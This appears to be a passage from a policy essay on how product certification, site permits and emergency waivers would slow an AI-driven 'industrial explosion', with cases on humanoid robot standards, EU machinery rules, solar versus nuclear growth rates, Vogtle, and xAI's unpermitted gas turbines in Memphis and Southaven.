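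Over the same quarter, investment in housing, which needs a permit for nearly every project, fell at a rate of 3.3%. Wiseman cites high mortgage rates, and Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, adds that data centres crowded out home building. Data centres need permits too, so permits alone can't explain why their construction boomed while home building shrank.

Semiconductors make up roughly half of the capital in an AI data centre, electrical equipment about a tenth, and construction and machinery about 7% each. The chips need no design approval, and private laboratories test much of the electrical equipment. The building needs local permits, but it is usually a conventional structure with a lot of cooling.

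AI's share of power investment is harder to separate out, because the national accounts record what utilities build but not which customers it is for. Apart from reactors, new power plants and transmission lines mostly need siting permits rather than product certification. So even a very large increase in AI investment would add little to the 6 to 10%, unless new reactors supplied much of the electricity.

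Permits can still keep chips from being used. A $1 billion data centre contains about $70 million of construction and $500 million of semiconductors, and all of those semiconductors stand idle if the building lacks power or permission to open. Developers can avoid part of this cost by ordering the chips late, though a slow permit still delays the data centre.

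## Which parts of robot, factory and energy production need certification

Most machines in the production loop can be used without a public body first approving their design. Reactors and aircraft are the main exceptions, and an economy of robot factories could probably manage without new designs of either. Most other products need only a private laboratory's test or the manufacturer's own declaration.

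The table covers new designs. The laboratory times are rough estimates, because laboratories rarely publish averages.

| Link | Approval in the US | Approval in the EU | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining equipment | Mine Safety and Health Administration, for some underground electrical and diesel equipment | Outside assessor for some underground equipment, otherwise the maker declares | Months underground, none at the surface |
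| Metals | None for the metal; state rules for boilers and pressure vessels | None for the metal; outside body for larger pressure vessels | Weeks for a vessel |
| Machine tools | None for the design | Maker declares; outside assessor for a few hand-loaded types | None, or a few months |
| Industrial robots | None for the design; often a private electrical listing | Maker or installer declares | None, or a few months |
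| Humanoid robots | As for industrial robots | Maker declares, unless machine learning performs a safety function | Uncertain, as no specific standard exists |
| Chips and computers | None for the chip; declaration or laboratory certificate on radio interference | Maker declares | Days to weeks |
| Factory buildings | Local building permit | Local or national building permit | Weeks to more than a year |
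| Solar panels and batteries | Private listing, which electrical and fire codes usually require | Maker declares; buyers usually want a laboratory certificate | Two to six months |
| Gas turbines | None for the design | Maker declares | None |
| Reactors | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | National nuclear regulator | 16 to 24 months for recent US construction permits, plus an operating licence; often several years in the EU |
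| Road vehicles | Maker certifies safety, Environmental Protection Agency certifies emissions | National type-approval authority | Months |
| Aircraft | FAA | EASA | Five to nine years in the US; about five in the EU for large aircraft |

An economy growing as fast as possible would also shift towards the parts of production with the lightest rules. On the fastest path in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, machinery, metals and electronics make up about 37% of output, compared with less than 4% in the United States today. Construction, which needs building permits but mostly for ordinary designs, makes up another 20%. Robot manufacturing makes up only 1.4%, but every other part of production would depend on it.

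### Robots in American factories

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) doesn't approve robot designs and has no standard specific to robots. Its rules instead require employers to keep workers away from moving parts and make sure machines can't start during repairs. Inspectors often come only after a complaint or an injury. Occupational Health & Safety's *Fuyao Agrees to Safety Overhaul After Worker Amputation* (2026) reports one such case at an Ohio glass factory, where a federal settlement required outside audits, more safety staff and $399,999 in penalties. Penalties of that size would hardly slow a company that was doubling its output every year.

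One OSHA rule works a little like product certification. Most electrical equipment in a workplace must be acceptable to the agency, which usually means that a laboratory OSHA recognises has tested and listed it. For a machine built for one customer, the manufacturer can instead rely on its own test data, which the employer keeps for inspectors. A company that built robots for its own factories might be able to use this route, though probably not for thousands of identical robots.

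The main technical standard for factory robots is ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The current edition of its first part (ISO, 2025) treats the robot as an incomplete machine, because its dangers depend on whether it is fitted with a gripper or a welding torch, for example, and on who can walk near it. The second part therefore covers the finished installation. The company that installs the robot assesses those risks, and a highly automated manufacturer could do this itself.

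### Humanoids without a standard of their own

Existing standards don't fit a humanoid that walks around a factory. ISO explains in its proposal for a new standard that ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of moving around, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing machines, and the one for service robots doesn't cover factories. Cutting the power makes an ordinary robot arm safer, but a two-legged robot that loses power may lose its balance and fall on someone.

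The new standard, ISO 25785-1, was still a committee draft in mid-2026. It covers only workplaces that are closed to the public or restrict public access, and ISO plans a second part on installation. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the drafting, says in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year schedule. Publication is therefore likely around mid-2028. DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1* dates the start of the European version to January 2026. In September, Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), an automated summary of a trade magazine's guide, reported that none of the five ISO texts for humanoid and legged robots that the guide examined had been published.

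Manufacturers haven't waited for standards before developing humanoid robots. China's industry ministry said in July 2026 that the country had developed more than 400 humanoid models, and a month later it proposed writing at least 100 key standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). In the United States, NIOSH, the workplace safety research agency, asked the public eight questions about humanoids in November 2026 but proposed no rules (Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Asks for Input on Keeping Workers Safe Around Humanoid Robots* (2026)).

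A missing standard makes a robot's safety harder to prove, but it doesn't make the robot illegal. In some ways it gives manufacturers more freedom, because they can choose their own methods. But a manufacturer is worse off if its robot later hurts someone and it can't point to an accepted standard that it followed.

### What the EU will require from January 2027

European law is stricter because it regulates the machine as well as the workplace. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Companies that build machines for their own use also have to comply, so a robot factory couldn't avoid the regulation by keeping its robots instead of selling them.

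For most machines, the manufacturer does the whole assessment and doesn't need an official's approval first. It identifies the hazards, removes or reduces them, documents the design, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, which indicates that a product meets EU rules. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey et al., 2025) describes outside evaluators as testing whether machines comply, but the regulation requires this only for certain categories.

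Six categories always need an outside assessor, called a notified body. Four of them, such as lifts for servicing vehicles, matter little here. The other two cover safety functions that depend on "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", whether the system is sold separately or built into a machine. For a built-in system, the assessor examines only that system, not the whole robot.

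A humanoid could therefore learn to walk and sort parts without an assessor, provided a conventional laser scanner and a fixed program stopped it when someone came near. If a learning system decided whether a person was in the way, an assessor would have to examine that system. It is less clear whether a model that stops learning before the robot goes on sale counts as self-evolving. Manufacturers can avoid the question by keeping machine learning out of the safety system, though their robots may then stop more often than necessary.

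A second list covers machines such as metal presses and plastics moulders that people load or unload by hand. Manufacturers can still assess these machines themselves if they follow official European standards that cover all the requirements. Otherwise they need an outside assessor. A press that a robot both loads and unloads isn't on the list, so automating a factory can remove a certification requirement. Scanners that detect people and controllers that run safety functions are also on the list, but factories can buy models that have already been assessed.

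Outside assessment need not delay every robot. The assessor can examine one example of a design, and the manufacturer then makes matching copies under its own controls. Or the assessor can approve the manufacturer's quality system. The assessor can also check each machine separately, which makes sense for one-off equipment but would be impractical for millions of robots.

The technical requirements may cause more trouble than the assessor. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must not act beyond its "defined task and movement space", which is easy to define for a welding robot but hard for a humanoid meant to do any job in the building. A power failure must not create a danger either, so designers of two-legged robots must find a way for them to collapse safely. These requirements apply only where the hazard exists, so a hall that nobody can enter while the robots are running needs much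 less protection than a shared workshop.

The European Commission can also add a category to the list of machines that need an assessor if it presents a serious risk and meets a further condition, such as a lack of suitable standards. Humanoids already lack such standards, so a few bad accidents could provide the evidence of serious risk that the Commission needs to add them.

### Closed factories and public places

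Where a robot works matters more for certification than its shape. In a closed factory, the owner can fence off robots, train the few people who enter and stop production for repairs. A robot on a street or in a home works around untrained people, including children, and around pets.

The robotics industry is moving away from safety fences. In September 2026, Agility Robotics unveiled a humanoid designed to work close to people (Claims Journal, *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, 2026). In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) expected humanoids to start leaving their cages within 18 months and considered the standards nowhere near ready. He quotes Erikk Cass of iMerit, who thinks humanoid makers are about a decade behind self-driving car companies in their systems for learning from failures. iMerit sells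 data services to such companies, so it has a commercial interest in saying this, but the comparison with cars is reasonable.

Perlo and colleagues find no adequate process for certifying robots that move freely through homes, shops and schools, and they doubt that today's consumer-product laboratories could provide one. They want national authorities to require safety evaluations before public use. Such a rule could delay household robots for years with little effect on the production loop, which doesn't depend on them.

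Some of the loop, however, runs through public places. Robots have to build power lines beside roads, and trucks have to carry ore and parts through towns. If lawmakers regulated every humanoid instead of only those that meet the public, the rules would also cover those in factories. Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, has urged American policymakers to prefer voluntary standards to binding rules, according to Le Fil Robotique. Voluntary standards would benefit her company, but also anyone trying to build robot factories quickly.

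### Energy without new reactors

Certification could do the most damage in energy production, because energy equipment takes the longest to reproduce itself. Binder measures this by payback time, which is how long a sector's equipment takes to produce enough output to replace itself, including everything its suppliers use. An economy's growth rate cannot exceed one divided by the longest payback time among its essential sectors.

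With today's mix of fuels, oil and gas extraction has the longest payback time, at about 40 days, and electricity generation follows at 30. Machine tools take 29 days and steel about 18. If solar panels supplied all the energy, the payback time for electricity would rise to almost 1.6 years, while machine tools would still take 29 days. That alone would limit growth to 0.64 a year, and the whole economy in Binder's model manages 0.48. With today's fuels it reaches 1.15, or about 1.5 if energy costs nothing. (These rates are higher than the earlier 0.79 because this version leaves out equipment that exists only to serve human workers.)

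Solar panels and batteries need laboratory tests rather than the kind of licence a nuclear reactor needs. Tests for a new panel typically include 1,000 hours (about six weeks) in hot, damp air, while large batteries need electrical and fire tests. Once the equipment has passed, only the sites where it is installed need approval.

Gas turbines are an even clearer case, because some are modified aircraft engines. An engine needs a type certificate before it can power an airliner, but a similar machine can generate electricity on the ground without one. Boom Supersonic, which is developing a supersonic airliner, announced in December 2025 that it would sell a power turbine based on its engine to a data-centre developer. It could earn money from the technology years before any regulator approved the aircraft.

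Comparing the energy sources in *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows how much growth would be lost without new reactors. Each row assumes that one source supplies the whole grid, and the last two rows use projected costs for 2030.

| Energy supply | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Today's fossil-heavy mix | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| The same, with oil and gas extraction needing five times the capital | 0.58 | 1.2 years |
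| Nuclear | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.45 | 1.5 years |

On these figures, replacing reactors with solar power lengthens the doubling time by about two months. After five years, the solar economy would be 22% smaller than the nuclear one. Four hours of battery storage won't power a factory through the night, as Binder acknowledges, so the real gap would be wider unless storage became much cheaper or factories shut down after dark.

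But the comparison also leaves out delays, which hurt reactors more than solar. Suppose reactors made up a fifth of all capital in the nuclear economy. By the earlier formula for fixed delays, leaving each finished reactor idle for one year would cut growth from 0.50 to 0.45 and eliminate the advantage over solar. Vogtle 3 took ten years to build, while a solar farm can take less than one. Construction time alone might therefore eliminate reactors' advantage, even if the NRC approved them instantly.

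Gas could also cover the first few years. Binder estimates that geology would not seriously limit the gas supply until the world had eight to ten times today's capital, about three doublings away. Burning that much gas would greatly damage the climate, and a government that refused to allow it would need solar power or reactors sooner. A cloudy country with little spare land and no gas would lose more by giving up reactors than the table suggests.

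More advanced solar technology would favour copying over licensing even more. Binder sketches a panel that resembles a sheet of agricultural plastic and is designed to last only one year, with iron-air batteries for storage. He calculates that such a system, even with 1,000-kilometre power lines, could double in about 16 days if energy were the only constraint. He and Moorhouse discussed why a fast-growing economy would want cheap, disposable infrastructure.

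Today's solar tests are designed for buyers who want panels to last for decades, so a panel built to last one year might fail tests it doesn't need to pass. If the energy supply doubled every 16 days, a six-week test would span more than two and a half doublings, though the factory could keep making its previous panel design in the meantime.

### Copying existing aircraft

New aircraft types take a long time to certify, but by the same reasoning they matter less than that delay suggests. Boeing and Airbus can keep building their existing models, and heavy industry mostly moves its goods by other means. According to figures Binder uses, a long-haul aircraft needs 6.5 megajoules to carry a tonne one kilometre, about 30 times as much as electric rail and 160 times as much as the largest container ships. Chips are light and valuable enough to fly, but existing cargo aircraft can carry them.

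By a rough calculation, going without a new aircraft type would slow growth only slightly. Aircraft accounted for about 3% of what American businesses spent on equipment and structures in 2025. If they were also 3% of the capital in an automated economy, a new type that did the same work with a fifth less capital would reduce the total capital the economy needs by 0.6%. That would raise Binder's growth rate from 0.79 to 0.795, so doing without the new type for five years would leave the economy about 2% smaller.

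Copying an approved aircraft design has limits too. A new factory needs production approval, and the FAA can restrict output at an existing one. It capped 737 MAX production at 38 a month in early 2024 and didn't allow 42 until October 2025. American airlines also need two pilots in each cockpit, even for freight, so a fleet that doubled every year would soon run out of pilots. An airliner that flew itself would be a new design or a major change to an old one, so it would need the approval that copying avoids. If air freight became essential to the loop, certification would matter much more than it does in this calculation.

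### Insurers, fire codes and single parts

Manufacturers may need certification even where the law doesn't require it, because customers or insurers can demand it. Chipmakers commonly want a new tool evaluated against an industry safety guideline before they accept it. The factory insurer FM runs its own laboratories and approves sprinklers and roofing. Shipowners usually need a certificate from a private classification society to insure a ship. Robot customers might also insist on a certificate.

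Private certification requirements can change faster than public ones. In Davidson and Hadshar's example, a robot does $240,000 worth of work a year, so a three-month wait for a certificate costs its owner $60,000, more than half the price of the robot. An owner with thousands of robots would have reason to bear the risk of accidents itself or pay a laboratory to work faster. Laboratories can also charge more and expand when demand rises. In the United States, however, they need OSHA's recognition before their listings satisfy its rules, so private certification still depends partly on a public agency.

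Fire codes are harder to avoid because they protect the neighbours as well as the owner. American model codes generally require large battery installations to use listed equipment, and often require tests of whether a fire in one unit would spread to the next. The local fire official may ask for more. Binder's iron-air batteries use a water-based electrolyte, which should make the fire tests easier to pass, but they can release hydrogen. Getting a new battery design through these requirements probably takes months rather than years.

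Local governments can also regulate robots for reasons unrelated to their design. San Mateo County in California has advanced a measure that would make businesses choose among three remedies for workers displaced by autonomous robots, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *San Mateo County Advances Worker Protections for Autonomous Robots* (2026). The measure could make robots expensive to use there even if they pass every safety test.

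Some small but essential parts already need a licence or certificate. Many steel mills measure the thickness of hot metal with gauges that contain radioactive material, and a mill needs a licence to own one. A robot with a wireless connection contains a radio transmitter that needs its own certificate.

These parts are easy to replace or copy. Some mills use X-ray gauges, which contain no radioactive material, and robot makers can buy radio modules that are already certified. Safety software that learns is a harder case. A manufacturer might want to update it every week, and the assessor might have to review each update that changed an approved safety function. The robots could keep using the old version as long as it was good enough for the new job.

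## Product certification compared with siting and environmental permits

A solar panel or gas turbine may need no design approval, but it still needs a site. In the United States, getting permission to use the site usually takes longer than testing the product. Many projects also have to wait for grid connections and scarce equipment. New reactors are the main exception, because the regulator has to review both the design and the site. Building them has then taken longer than either review.

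### Four projects, phase by phase

| Project | Product approval | Site and environmental approval | Other waits | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vogtle 3, a reactor in Georgia | March 2002 to January 2006; revised design, May 2007 to December 2011 | August 2006 to February 2012 (5 years 6 months) | 13 months before the first main concrete; a year of fuelling and start-up tests | March 2013 to August 2022 (9 years 5 months) |
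| Cardinal–Hickory Creek, a 102-mile power line from Iowa to Wisconsin | None | October 2016 to January 2020 (3 years 3 months) | Almost five years between regional planners' approval and the federal review; lawsuits until 2024 | 2021 to September 2024 |
| Gemini, a 690-megawatt solar farm with batteries in Nevada | Laboratory tests only | July 2018 to May 2020 (22 months) | About a year and a half before construction | About two years, ending in 2024 |
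| Colossus, xAI's first data centre in Memphis, Tennessee | None for the chips | Air permit in July 2025, a year after opening | First large grid supply in May 2025, 11 months after opening | About four months in 2024, inside an existing factory |

Southern Nuclear applied on 15 August 2006 for an early site permit for two more reactors at Vogtle, which already had two (NRC, *Issued Early Site Permit*). It applied for a combined licence in 2008 (Schneider 2025, *A series of firsts delivers new Plant Vogtle units*). The final environmental statement was issued in April 2011, the mandatory hearing was held that September, and the commissioners approved the licence on 9 February 2012 (NRC, *Issued Combined Licenses and Limited Work Authorizations for Vogtle*). The NRC had certified the reactor design, Westinghouse's AP1000, in 2006, but Westinghouse then revised it. The NRC approved the revised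 design less than two months before the licence, so design approval was probably the last requirement to be met.

Construction took much longer. It began in March 2013, and Southern Nuclear and its sister company Georgia Power took over the project in 2017 after Westinghouse went bankrupt (World Nuclear News' *Vogtle in-service dates and cost forecast revised*). In October 2021 Georgia Power blamed its latest delay mainly on construction problems and the time needed for testing (AlbanyCEO's *Georgia Power Adjusts Schedule for Vogtle Units 3 & 4*, 2021). This is fairly good evidence of the cause, since a company has little reason to blame its own building site if it can blame a regulator.

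Regulation caused some of the later delay. The builders installed reinforcing steel that didn't match the approved design, and they needed a licence amendment before they could pour the first main concrete. Opponents also challenged the licence in court, but work continued and they lost in 2013. Vogtle Unit 3 entered commercial operation on 31 July 2023 and Unit 4 on 29 April 2024 (Renewable Energy Magazine's *Vogtle Unit 4 Enters Commercial Operation in Georgia* (2024)). Each took a little over ten years from the start of construction, so repeating the design on the same site saved no time.

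Lawsuits did more to delay the power line. The builders finished nearly all of it while opponents fought over about a mile that crossed a wildlife refuge beside the Mississippi. A federal judge blocked the crossing twice, and an appeals court removed the last obstacle in May 2024. The line could not carry power between the two states without the crossing, so a dispute over 1% of the route held up the whole connection.

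Faster construction would make approvals a larger share of a project's total time. At Vogtle 3, licensing took about a third of the 17 years between the first application and commercial operation. If robots had done everything after the licence ten times as fast, that work would have taken 14 months instead of eleven and a half years, and licensing would have taken more than four-fifths of the total. With the same speedup, Gemini's federal review would have gone from about a third of the total to about four-fifths.

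### Environmental reviews and grid queues

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a project before they approve it, fund it or let it use federal land. The most demanding kind of study is an environmental impact statement. For statements finished in 2024, the median time from the formal notice to the final statement was 2.2 years, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025). That was 28% less than in 2020. An economy that doubled every year would grow to about four and a half times its original size during a 2.2-year review.

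Most projects never need a full environmental impact statement. The Council on Environmental Quality (2025), the White House office that oversees NEPA, says these statements make up roughly 1% of environmental analyses under the law. The Congressional Research Service's *National Environmental Policy Act* explains that a shorter environmental assessment should take no more than a year and 75 pages. A factory on private land may need no federal review at all. But the 2.2-year figure excludes the work before the formal notice and any lawsuit after the decision. Large power lines and mines on federal land, which an industrial explosion would need in large numbers, are among the projects most likely to need the full statement.

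Connecting a power plant to the grid often takes longer. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that plants that opened in 2023 took a median of about five years to go from requesting a connection to operating, compared with less than two years for those that opened in 2008. During that time, grid operators study how the plant would affect the network, developers raise money and build the plant, and new lines may be needed. The five years overlap with the permits and construction in the table, so they shouldn't be added to them. Developers withdraw most requests, sometimes because the studies show they would have to pay for expensive upgrades. Since 2023, federal rules have required grid operators to study requests in groups and charge developers who drop out late.

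A factory can avoid the queue by generating its own electricity. It then needs turbines or panels, and often an air permit.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The US Supreme Court made environmental reviews easier to defend in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided in May 2025. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a basin in Utah. A lower court rejected the approval because the board hadn't fully studied the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed the ruling without dissent and told judges to defer to agencies on how much to study. White House guidance, as quoted by the National Law Review, says that agencies need not analyse the effects of projects that are separate in time or place, or that a third party would have to start.

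The ruling should shorten reviews and discourage some lawsuits, but it doesn't remove the duty to write a statement. It also has no effect on local zoning or state law.

The budget law of July 2025 went further, letting a developer pay 125% of the expected cost of a review to get a deadline of one year for an impact statement or six months for an assessment. That December, the House of Representatives passed a broader bill, the SPEED Act, which would give opponents 150 days to sue, and sent it to the Senate. The Council on Environmental Quality also withdrew its government-wide NEPA regulations, which originated in a 1977 order by President Carter (Federal Register (2026)), so each agency now relies on its own procedures. The 2024 figures predate all of this, and reviews may have become considerably faster since.

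A separate law, the Clean Air Act, requires a company to get an air permit before it starts building a major source of pollution. Current rules forbid even laying foundations for the polluting equipment before then, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Seeks to Loosen Air Permitting to Speed Up Data Centers* (2026). In May 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed letting companies build the parts that emit nothing while they wait for the permit (Roth and Fisher, 2026, *EPA Proposes New Rule Clarifying “Begin Actual Construction” under Clean Air Act*). The review would take as long as before but would overlap with construction.

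Some local governments have paused new data-centre projects. St. Charles, Missouri, imposed a one-year moratorium in August 2025, after residents objected to a large project. DeKalb County, Georgia, imposed a shorter moratorium that summer and later extended it. More reviewers or better paperwork can't shorten a moratorium, because nobody is processing applications. A developer can apply in a neighbouring county instead, unless people there have the same concerns about water, noise and electricity bills.

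### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

The AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, didn't wait for the grid or for an air permit. Its Memphis data centre began operating in June 2024 on gas turbines, and xAI eventually installed 35 of them without permits, according to *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025) by the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents opponents of the project. The Tri-State Defender, a local newspaper, also counts more than 30 turbines and says they ran under an exemption for equipment that stays less than 364 days.

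According to the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, the county health department defended the turbines by citing an exemption for "nonroad engines", a category that typically covers equipment such as construction machinery. In July 2025 the department gave xAI a permit for 15 permanent turbines. The NAACP and a local group appealed, but the county's air pollution board voted six to one to end the appeal.

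xAI then did the same thing on a larger scale across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power its second data centre, Colossus 2. In July 2025 the state's environmental regulator told the company that it needed no permit, because each turbine sat on a trailer and would stay less than 12 months. xAI started with 18 turbines that August and had 46 by May 2026 and 69 by July, as reported in Mississippi Today's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* (2026). The number had doubled almost twice in 11 months, which is faster than the machine stock would grow at the start of an industrial explosion. (xAI got the turbines from existing manufacturers, of course, and didn't have to build the factories that made them.)

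The opponents thought it absurd to call such a plant mobile. They told the court that each turbine weighs 200,000 pounds and is more than 100 feet long (Bloomberg Government, *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down*, 2026). They also said the first 27 turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides and 19 tons of formaldehyde a year, half a mile from the nearest homes (Earthjustice, *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*).

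Federal regulators have partly supported each side. In a passage quoted by the NAACP, the EPA wrote that it had historically regulated even portable turbines as stationary sources. Its new turbine rule, summarised in *New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026), created a category for temporary turbines, which get lighter monitoring and can stay for up to 24 months. Owners can't extend that period by replacing one temporary turbine with another. In March 2026 the EPA's air chief nevertheless said that the agency was considering treating large generators at data centres as mobile, according to *'Mobile' Sources For On-Site Generation May Be A Risky Bet* (Collins and Boudreau, 2026).

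The NAACP sued xAI in April 2026 and in May asked for an order to stop the turbines. In June the US Justice Department tried to have the case dismissed, citing national security. Judge Debra Brown ruled on 19 October that the government could join the case but couldn't end it against the plaintiffs' wishes (The Dispute Index, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*, 2026). On 30 October she also rejected xAI's request to dismiss it, finding that the turbines are not mobile sources under the rules Mississippi had adopted and that the state's letter to xAI didn't bind the court (Stan, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, 2026). The ruling lets the case continue without deciding whether xAI broke the law (Bot Mutiny, *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*, 2026).

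Under a state order of 30 July 2026, xAI agreed to start removing its temporary turbines on 18 August and to stop the last by 14 July 2027. The state let 13 of them run past their 12-month limit because suppliers were late with the permanent turbines, Mississippi Today reports. The state's permit board had approved 41 permanent turbines in March (Hardiman, in *XAI Mississippi air permit appealed by SELC*). The Southern Environmental Law Center (2026), which appealed, says officials later admitted that they had based the timetable for that approval on xAI's schedule. xAI expected to finish the permanent plant in early 2027, according to Our Tupelo (2026).

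Temporary turbines gave xAI its power about a year and a half before the permanent plant could supply it. The permit accounts for only about the first seven months of that gap, from August 2025 to March 2026. Construction and late equipment account for the rest, although xAI might have ordered and built sooner if it could have started without a permit.

The financial risk may have looked acceptable to xAI. The NAACP wants penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation, or $45 million a year. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a violation and imposed the maximum, the penalties would total $1.2 billion a year, about 6% of the $20 billion that xAI is investing in Mississippi. An order to shut down would harm the company far more. xAI told the court that a sudden loss of power would make its chatbot Grok largely stop working, according to a report carried by Webull.

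This approach works only if the product needs no approval. xAI could bring in turbines because manufacturers already sold them and the only dispute was over where they could run. It couldn't have done the same with a new type of reactor, because nobody could have legally supplied the fuel before the NRC had reviewed the reactor.

### One design approval or thousands of site permits

An industry that starts with 100 identical plants and doubles every year has 3,200 after five years. It needs one design approval and 3,100 new site permits, 1,600 of them in the fifth year. A slow design approval therefore delays only the first plant, while slow site reviews recur with every doubling and so lower the growth rate. They lower it less than a wait after construction would.

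Sites also become harder to find as the industry grows. The United States has a little over 3,000 counties, so 3,200 plants would mean about one per county. Five more doublings would bring that to more than 30. Towns have imposed moratoria over a single large data centre, and local opposition would probably not ease as the number of plants grew.

Grouping many plants on one remote site and reusing earlier studies would reduce the permitting work, but neither would help much with power lines, which have to cross the land between the plants and their customers.

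A legislature or regulator can also replace a site permit with a product certificate. The EPA's turbine rule partly sets this up. According to the law firm Clark Hill, a portable turbine would no longer count as stationary if it met the definition of a nonroad engine and was certified to emission standards for such engines, which the EPA has yet to write. Once those standards existed, a manufacturer could certify a model once, and its customers might no longer need an air permit at each site. An industry that doubled every year would benefit greatly, even if the certificate took longer than one permit does now. But people living nearby would lose the chance to object before the turbines arrived, and a certificate for one turbine doesn't account for the combined pollution from 69 of them.

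### If sites were no longer a problem

Governments sometimes waive site permits for projects they badly want. If they did so for a whole industry, product approval could become the next cause of delay. People who consider certification the deeper problem can cite the Vogtle nuclear plant. Southern Nuclear received its early site permit in August 2009, but the NRC didn't approve the revised reactor design until December 2011. Without any site review, the company might have received its licence only a few weeks earlier.

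Turkey Point in Florida is evidence that site review can delay a project even after its design is approved. The owner chose the AP1000 design for two new reactors but didn't get a licence until April 2018, more than six years after the NRC had approved the design. Reviewers spent some of that time on design problems found after the approval, but much of it went to questions about the site. The owner still hasn't built the reactors.

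The construction permits of 2026 give a rough estimate of how much time a reactor developer would save without site reviews. Clinch River, which already had an early site permit, got its construction permit three to eight months faster than Long Mott and Kemmerer, but still waited 16 months. Removing site reviews might save a few months and leave well over a year of review, with the operating licence still to come. Three cases can't establish this, especially since Clinch River's boiling-water reactor is also the most conventional of the three designs.

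If siting and environmental permits no longer held projects up, product approval would probably be the longest regulatory wait for a reactor type not yet approved anywhere. But other energy sources could expand in the meantime. A solar farm or gas plant would face almost no regulatory wait, though its builders would have to wait for panels, transformers and turbines, as xAI is already doing with the permanent turbines for Southaven.

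## Emergency powers, exemptions and pressure from the state

Governments have waived hardware approvals in emergencies, sometimes within days, and they permanently exempt much of the hardware they operate. But most of these exemptions have covered building sites, familiar products or machines that only the state would use. The American reactor programme that began in 2025 is a better test, because it is meant to move new designs from government test sites into ordinary commercial use.

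### Ventilators in 2020

In a declared emergency, the FDA can authorise a medical device that it hasn't approved. It has to conclude that the device may be effective, that the likely benefits outweigh the risks, and that no adequate approved alternative is available. The agency used this power for ventilators on 24 March 2020, when hospitals feared they would run out during the Covid-19 pandemic. Makers could then skip the ordinary comparison with a device already on sale, which typically takes about five months. Many emergency authorisations took days or weeks.

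The federal government ordered nearly 200,000 ventilators that year, many of them models the FDA had already cleared. General Motors had never made a ventilator, but by early September it had built 30,000 with Ventec, a small manufacturer. They used a simplified version of a Ventec machine. A few designs were entirely new. NASA engineers developed one called VITAL in 37 days, and the FDA authorised it on 30 April.

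Hospitals needed fewer ventilators than expected and most of the new ones went into storage, so there is little evidence about their safety. In March 2020 the FDA let companies sell antibody tests without any review, but it found that many were inaccurate and began requiring applications in May. The ventilator authorisation stayed in effect after the public health emergency expired in May 2023 because it depends on a separate declaration. The FDA promised manufacturers 180 days' notice before ending the authorisation.

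The ventilator exemption is good evidence that a regulator can drop its usual review when the need is obvious, even for products made by the tens of thousands. It is weaker evidence about aircraft or reactors, because it saved months rather than years, and a faulty ventilator usually endangers one patient, with medical staff nearby.

### Terminals, border barriers and old power plants

Germany lost most of its Russian gas in 2022 and needed terminals to import liquefied gas by sea. A law in force from 1 June let officials skip the environmental impact assessment for a floating terminal if it would help avert a gas shortage. The law also cut the time for public objections and sent lawsuits straight to the country's highest administrative court. The first terminal, at Wilhelmshaven, opened that December, about seven months after construction began, while such projects usually take several years.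 Two more were running by the spring of 2023. The terminals had no major accident in their first years, although environmental groups objected to the chlorine that Wilhelmshaven discharged into the sea. The law covers only the sites it lists, and permits to import fossil gas under it end by 2043.

The main equipment at Wilhelmshaven was a ship, built in 2018, that turns liquefied gas back into vapour. This complicated hardware had passed its inspections years earlier, so Germany sped up only a pier and some pipelines.

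A 1996 statute, which Congress strengthened in 2005, gives the Secretary of Homeland Security one of the broadest waiver powers in American law. The secretary can waive any legal requirement that would slow the construction of barriers on the Mexican border. The power has no end date, and opponents can challenge a waiver only on constitutional grounds. In 2008 Michael Chertoff, then the secretary, waived more than 30 laws along about 470 miles of border. The first Trump administration relied heavily on the same power to build roughly 450 miles of barrier, mostly to replace older ones. Nobody has measured the time saved, but the waivers covered environmental reviews, which can take years. Federal auditors reported in 2023 that the construction had damaged Native American cultural sites and blocked the movement of wildlife.

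Even with the border waivers, the government had to buy private land, especially in Texas, where some owners fought in court for years. A steel fence also needs no design approval, so the waivers show how far a legislature will go to remove siting permits, but not whether it would excuse a new machine from testing.

The Energy Department's emergency orders have even less to do with product certification. Under the Federal Power Act, the department can order a power plant to run in an emergency, and the owner can't be punished if complying breaks environmental rules. An order that conflicts with those rules lasts up to 90 days, but the department can renew it. In May 2025 it ordered the Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay open, eight days before the plant was due to close, and it renewed the order each time it ran out that year. The plant was decades old, so the order didn't bypass certification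 or save construction time, and the plant's pollution continued. The case is better evidence that the government can extend a temporary power for as long as it wants.

### Aircraft and reactors that governments operate

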